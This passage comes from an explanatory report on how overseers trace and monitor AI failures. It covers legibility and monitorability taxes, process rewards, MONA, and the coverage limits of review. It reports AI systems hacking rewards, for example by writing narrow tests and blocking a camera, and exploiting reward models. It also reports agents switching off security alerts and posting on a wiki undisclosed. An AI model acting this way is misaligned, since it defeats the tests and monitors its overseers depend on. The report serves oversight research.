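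Such a collection can't show how often companies find the cause of a failure, because a solved case like the one about goblins is easy to publish, while an unsolved one may be embarrassing or reveal commercial secrets. The October disclosures show that OpenAI sometimes publishes cases it can't explain, but they don't show how many more it hasn't published. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some findings and may not use the best methods of causal analysis.

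Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct a failure without the company's help. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a long-dormant German wiki and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode. The wiki preserved the posts, but the training records that might explain them were at OpenAI.

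## What attributability costs in capability and coverage

The main drawbacks of complete logs are the storage they need and the loss of privacy. Other ways of making errors traceable can make the AI system less capable or take up its overseers' time. A model that has to write solutions people can check may solve fewer problems. Overseers who spend an hour tracing one failure can't spend that hour looking for others, which reduces coverage, the share and kinds of failure that a protocol can detect.

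### The accuracy lost to checkable solutions

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) provides an early measurement of the capability lost in exchange for attributability. The researchers trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. When they rewarded only the right final answer, the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, although the answers were still right. According to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimized ones.

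The researchers then trained a model, the prover, against a much smaller verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. In a "helpful" role, the prover earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In a "sneaky" role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes the latest solutions of both kinds, and the process repeats.

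By the end of training, people found the helpful solutions as easy to judge as those of the starting model. The prover was much more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the model trained only on answers, a shortfall known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60 percent for the prover and 80 percent for the model trained only on answers.

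The experiment is only indirect evidence about attribution. The human judges had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct and didn't have to find the wrong step. Errors are probably easier to find in solutions that are easier to judge, but nobody measured this.

Kim and Lee think the tax arises from training one model to do two jobs. They trained a solver only to get right answers, and then a separate translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier. The solver was right 57.0 percent of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9 percent of the time. A single model trained to do both was right only 22.3 percent of the time. But the models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They acknowledge that the single model may have done badly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

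A translator can also make errors harder to attribute. Training rewards it for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier, but not for preserving the solver's steps. If the solver reaches the right answer by a faulty method, the translator may write a sound derivation that hides the fault. It may also introduce a mistake the solver never made. The translation makes the answer easier to check, but overseers still need the solver's original solution to find out how the solver went wrong.

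### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) examines the model's own reasoning instead of a translation. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent cheated. OpenAI measured it with 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to find evidence of why the model's behaviour changed.
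- **Process:** experts list the few valid ways of solving a problem, and the monitor has to tell which one the model used.
- **Outcome property:** the monitor has to predict something measurable about the output, such as whether a program exploits its tests.

Identifying what caused a change or which method was used is close to attribution, while predicting a property of the output requires only detection. The score, g-mean², builds on a standard measure that multiplies the share of real cases a monitor flags by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80 percent of real cases and clears 90 percent of others would score 0.72, and one that flags everything would score 0.

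Interventions need an extra precaution, which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. A monitor can't find the effect of a hint that had none, so the score includes only problems where

rate of the behaviour with the hint − rate without it > 0

With 30 samples of each kind, a useless hint appears to have a positive effect about half the time, by chance. The monitor then loses points for missing a cause that didn't exist. OpenAI now uses 60 percent of the samples to choose the problems and the rest to calculate the score. This split showed that an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run was probably noise.

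OpenAI found that models are easier to monitor when they reason for longer. It also trained models of different sizes and compared them at equal capability. A smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than a larger one, because the larger model can do more of its thinking in its activations for each word it writes. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. This takes more computing power, and the large model would perform slightly better with the same amount. OpenAI calls this trade-off the monitorability tax. Its estimate of the tax is rough because it trained each model only once and measured capability only in mathematics, science and programming.

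Overseers may be able to take on some of this burden only when they need to. OpenAI tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. The reasoning that models wrote before answering these questions was more informative to monitors than the answers. An investigator could limit such questions to failed runs, although OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

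Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured how much monitorability developers can recover without giving up short reasoning. They first trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly. On graduate-level science questions, its monitorability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, according to another model that judged whether the reasoning was complete and readable. They then trained it to write reasoning that said more about its answer, using the reward

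[log P(answer after its own reasoning) − log average P(answer after each sampled chain of reasoning)] / length of answer

Suppose the model attempts a question four times. One answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and close to zero after the other three chains, so its average probability across the four is about 0.2. Before dividing by length, the reward is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. If the answer were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would not help a reader predict the answer.

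This training recovered 56.3 percent of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2 percent of the token savings. On competition mathematics it recovered only 23.6 percent and kept 72.5 percent of the savings, but the model solved at least as many problems as before. In a smaller model that had not gone through the first training, the method shortened reasoning about harmful requests by about a tenth. A monitor also predicted more accurately from partial reasoning whether the response would be safe, with balanced accuracy rising from 63.8 to 74.6 percent.

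In a test closer to attribution, they looked for passages of reasoning that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On the science questions, only 41.9 percent of the original model's chains of thought contained such a passage. The figure was 37.4 percent after the model learned to be brief, and 40.9 to 41.9 percent after the further training. These differences could be due to chance. So in more than half of the cases, an investigator could read clear and complete reasoning without finding any single passage that mattered this much.

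The relationship between capability and monitorability varies. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that more capable versions of one small model, Qwen3-4B, tended to be less monitorable in mathematics but more monitorable in programming. How developers train a model probably affects its monitorability more than its capability does. Training against a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning a worse record of what the model is doing, and Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to avoid strong pressure of this kind.

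### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

Step-by-step feedback has costs of its own. DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025, and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists three reasons:

1. It is hard to say what counts as a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Labels from models may be poor, and people can't label enough steps.
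3. The model being trained learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes computing power and complicates the process.

DeepSeek instead rewarded final answers that matched a key and programs that passed test cases. An early version called R1-Zero, trained with these rewards and no human examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on a mathematics competition.

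The third reason, that models exploit learned reward models, has little to do with scoring steps. DeepSeek objected to any learned judge under heavy training pressure, so it also rejected learned reward models that score only the outcome of reasoning tasks. It still found process reward models good at choosing the best of several finished solutions and at guiding a search. A developer could therefore train on final answers and keep a process reward model for examining failures, without reducing the trained model's capability.

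DeepSeek accepted a slight loss in performance to make R1's reasoning easier to read. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek gave R1 extra reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered programming scores slightly.

Step feedback can also improve performance. It did for Lightman and colleagues, but they used their reward model to choose among finished solutions, a use DeepSeek also found worthwhile. Jia and colleagues proved that final results can be enough to learn from when the data coverage is good, but the results have to be reliable. Proofs may have no final answer to check, and DeepSeek later trained DeepSeekMath-V2 with a verifier that had to identify real flaws. In such work, feedback on the reasoning may be the only way to improve the system, so using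 it sacrifices little or no capability.

### Limiting what one step can gain from the next

Some failures involve several steps that all look acceptable. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward through at least two steps, each necessary but not enough by itself. An overseer who checks one step at a time may see nothing wrong.

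In one of their experiments, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns reward for tests that are valid and correct, whether or not they cover the whole task, and then for passing them. For example, suppose the program should recognise prime numbers, and the model tests it only on 4, 6 and 8. Every test is correct, but a program that always answers "not prime" passes them all. With invented figures, the rewards might be:

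| Tests | Reward for writing tests | Reward for passing them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the whole task | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Only 4, 6 and 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the test-writing step credit for the total, so the model learns to write narrow tests. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, gives each step credit only for

immediate reward + overseer's approval

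where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. Both sets of tests now earn 1.0 for the first step, so the model gains nothing by making the next step easy. If the overseer also noticed that the narrow tests were inadequate, the broad ones would earn more. The overseer has to predict how useful a step will be without seeing what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on simulated outcomes in another experiment, multi-step reward hacking returned.

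In the programming experiment, MONA scored lower on the measured reward than ordinary training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. A developer who looked only at the measured reward would have mistaken this gain for a capability cost. But the experiment had only two steps, and the researchers had told the model to write bad programs at first so that it had room to improve.

MONA should help with attribution, though Farquhar and colleagues didn't measure this. If the reward for a step doesn't depend on later steps, overseers can ask why that step earned approval without reconstructing the rest of the strategy. They would still have to look for cheating within a single step, such as a program that hardcodes the expected answers to its tests.

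MONA can also make a system less capable. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer asked to predict the move's value would probably have disapproved, so a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Developers can give each step credit for more of the steps that follow, but this also makes multi-step cheating more likely. In a simple simulated world, an agent with poor-quality approval needed credit for more later steps to do its task well, but an agent given credit for too many learned to block a camera and collect its reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

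### What each protocol leaves out

A protocol can be very good at locating the errors it notices and still miss most failures. Each of the five has characteristic gaps:

| Protocol | Failures it can leave out | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | flaws that neither debater finds or mentions; failures in use, if debates take place only in training | stronger debaters; debates about deployed work |
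| Recursive reward modeling | aspects of the work that no evaluator was asked about; errors that all the evaluators share | a search for missing questions; independent evidence |
| Process supervision | unwritten reasoning; omissions; faults spread over acceptable steps | lists of required steps; checks of the whole result |
| Audit | behaviour that nobody thinks to test; faults that appear after the audit | more varied tests; repeated audits |
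| Monitoring | workloads that nobody monitors; unwritten reasoning; harm from many reasonable actions | wider monitoring; checks of combined effects |

Unwritten reasoning limits both process supervision and monitoring. Anwar and colleagues distinguish three ways monitoring a chain of thought can fail: the text lacks the necessary information, the information is there but hard to understand, or the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from clear text. A better monitor can fix the third failure and perhaps the second, but it can't recover information the model never wrote down. Monitors did well in most of OpenAI's evaluations, but in one they did very badly at telling from a model's reasoning whether it was being sycophantic.

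Gaps in a model's written reasoning are serious when a reader can't fill them, such as when the model doesn't mention its reason for choosing one supplier over another. Guan and colleagues give an example of a gap that doesn't matter, in which a model does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor can fill in that step and still follow the work.

Omissions are hard to catch because there may be nothing in the record to mark as wrong. A step-by-step checker would pass the tests for 4, 6 and 8, since all three are correct. It could catch the omission if the task included a separate step for confirming that the tests cover both prime and non-prime numbers, because the gap would then be a visible failure to meet a requirement. But someone has to think of the requirement first, so this only helps with omissions that people can foresee.

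Monitoring has a simpler gap because some work may never reach the monitor. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day. The company monitors 7,000 of them, of which 1 percent (70) fail, and catches 80 percent of those failures (56). The other 3,000 tasks are experimental, and 3 percent of them (90) fail. The company therefore catches 56 of 160 failures, or 35 percent, although it records a catch rate of 80 percent. Agents can widen this gap, as when one of OpenAI's agents switched off security alerts in October 2026.

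### A thousand minutes of review

Even in work that overseers do monitor, locating errors takes time away from detecting them. In another invented example, a team has 1,000 minutes to review logs, 2 percent of which contain a failure. A quick check takes one minute per log. It flags 60 percent of the logs with failures and 3 percent of sound logs, but doesn't show where the failures began. A full reading takes twenty minutes per log and always locates the error. The team could use either method alone, or run the quick check first and fully read only the logs it flags.

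With the combined plan, the average time per log is

1 + 20 × (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 1.828 minutes

so the team covers 1,000/1.828 = 547 logs.

| Plan | Logs covered | Failures in those logs | Failures detected | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checks only | 1,000 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Full readings only | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quick checks, then full readings of flagged logs | 547 | about 11 | 6 or 7 | 6 or 7 |

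The combined plan locates more than six times as many errors as full readings alone, but detects only about half as many failures as quick checks alone. False alarms cause much of this shortfall. About 16 of the 23 logs that the team reads in full are sound, and reading them takes more than five hours. Without false alarms, the team could cover 806 logs and locate nearly ten errors.

It is optimistic to assume that a full reading always finds the error. If it found the error half the time, which is close to the best automated results on the short logs in Who&When, the combined plan would locate about three errors.

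More time would remove part of the trade-off. With 1,828 minutes, the team could check all 1,000 logs and locate the error in the 12 failures that the quick check detects, but it would still miss the other eight. A second check of a different kind would probably catch some of those if the quick check misses failures at random. If the quick check can't detect omissions at all, applying it to more logs wouldn't help the team locate any.

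The team could also read some logs at random, including ones the quick check has passed. Failures that the check misses occur in 0.8 percent of logs, so finding one would take 125 full readings on average, or 2,500 minutes. That is too slow to be the main method, but it may be the only way to learn what kind of failure the check misses.

### Which costs are unavoidable

The legibility tax seems to come mostly from current methods. Kim and Lee nearly eliminated it on one measure, and Anwar and colleagues recovered much of the monitorability lost to shorter reasoning. Limited budgets are the main reason reviewers have to trade off detecting errors against locating them. They are also the main reason step labels are hard to collect, except where experts can't agree on what a step is or whether it is right.

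The conflict with capability is harder to avoid when overseers must approve an action before the system takes it. A system that may take only actions whose purpose its overseers already understand will miss some good strategies, however much time the overseers have. Attribution doesn't require prior approval, because it happens after a failure. Experts understood Move 37 only after the game, and a developer could let a system try surprising strategies and then investigate those that fail. This works for a board game or a simulation, where a bad move does no lasting damage, but not for an agent that might delete a hospital's records.

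The limit on coverage is also unavoidable when a failure has no single decisive step. A longer investigation may show how thirty reasonable actions combined to cause harm, and overseers can then change the rules for combining such actions. But if the protocol requires investigators to name one faulty step, they will have to leave these failures out or choose a step arbitrarily.
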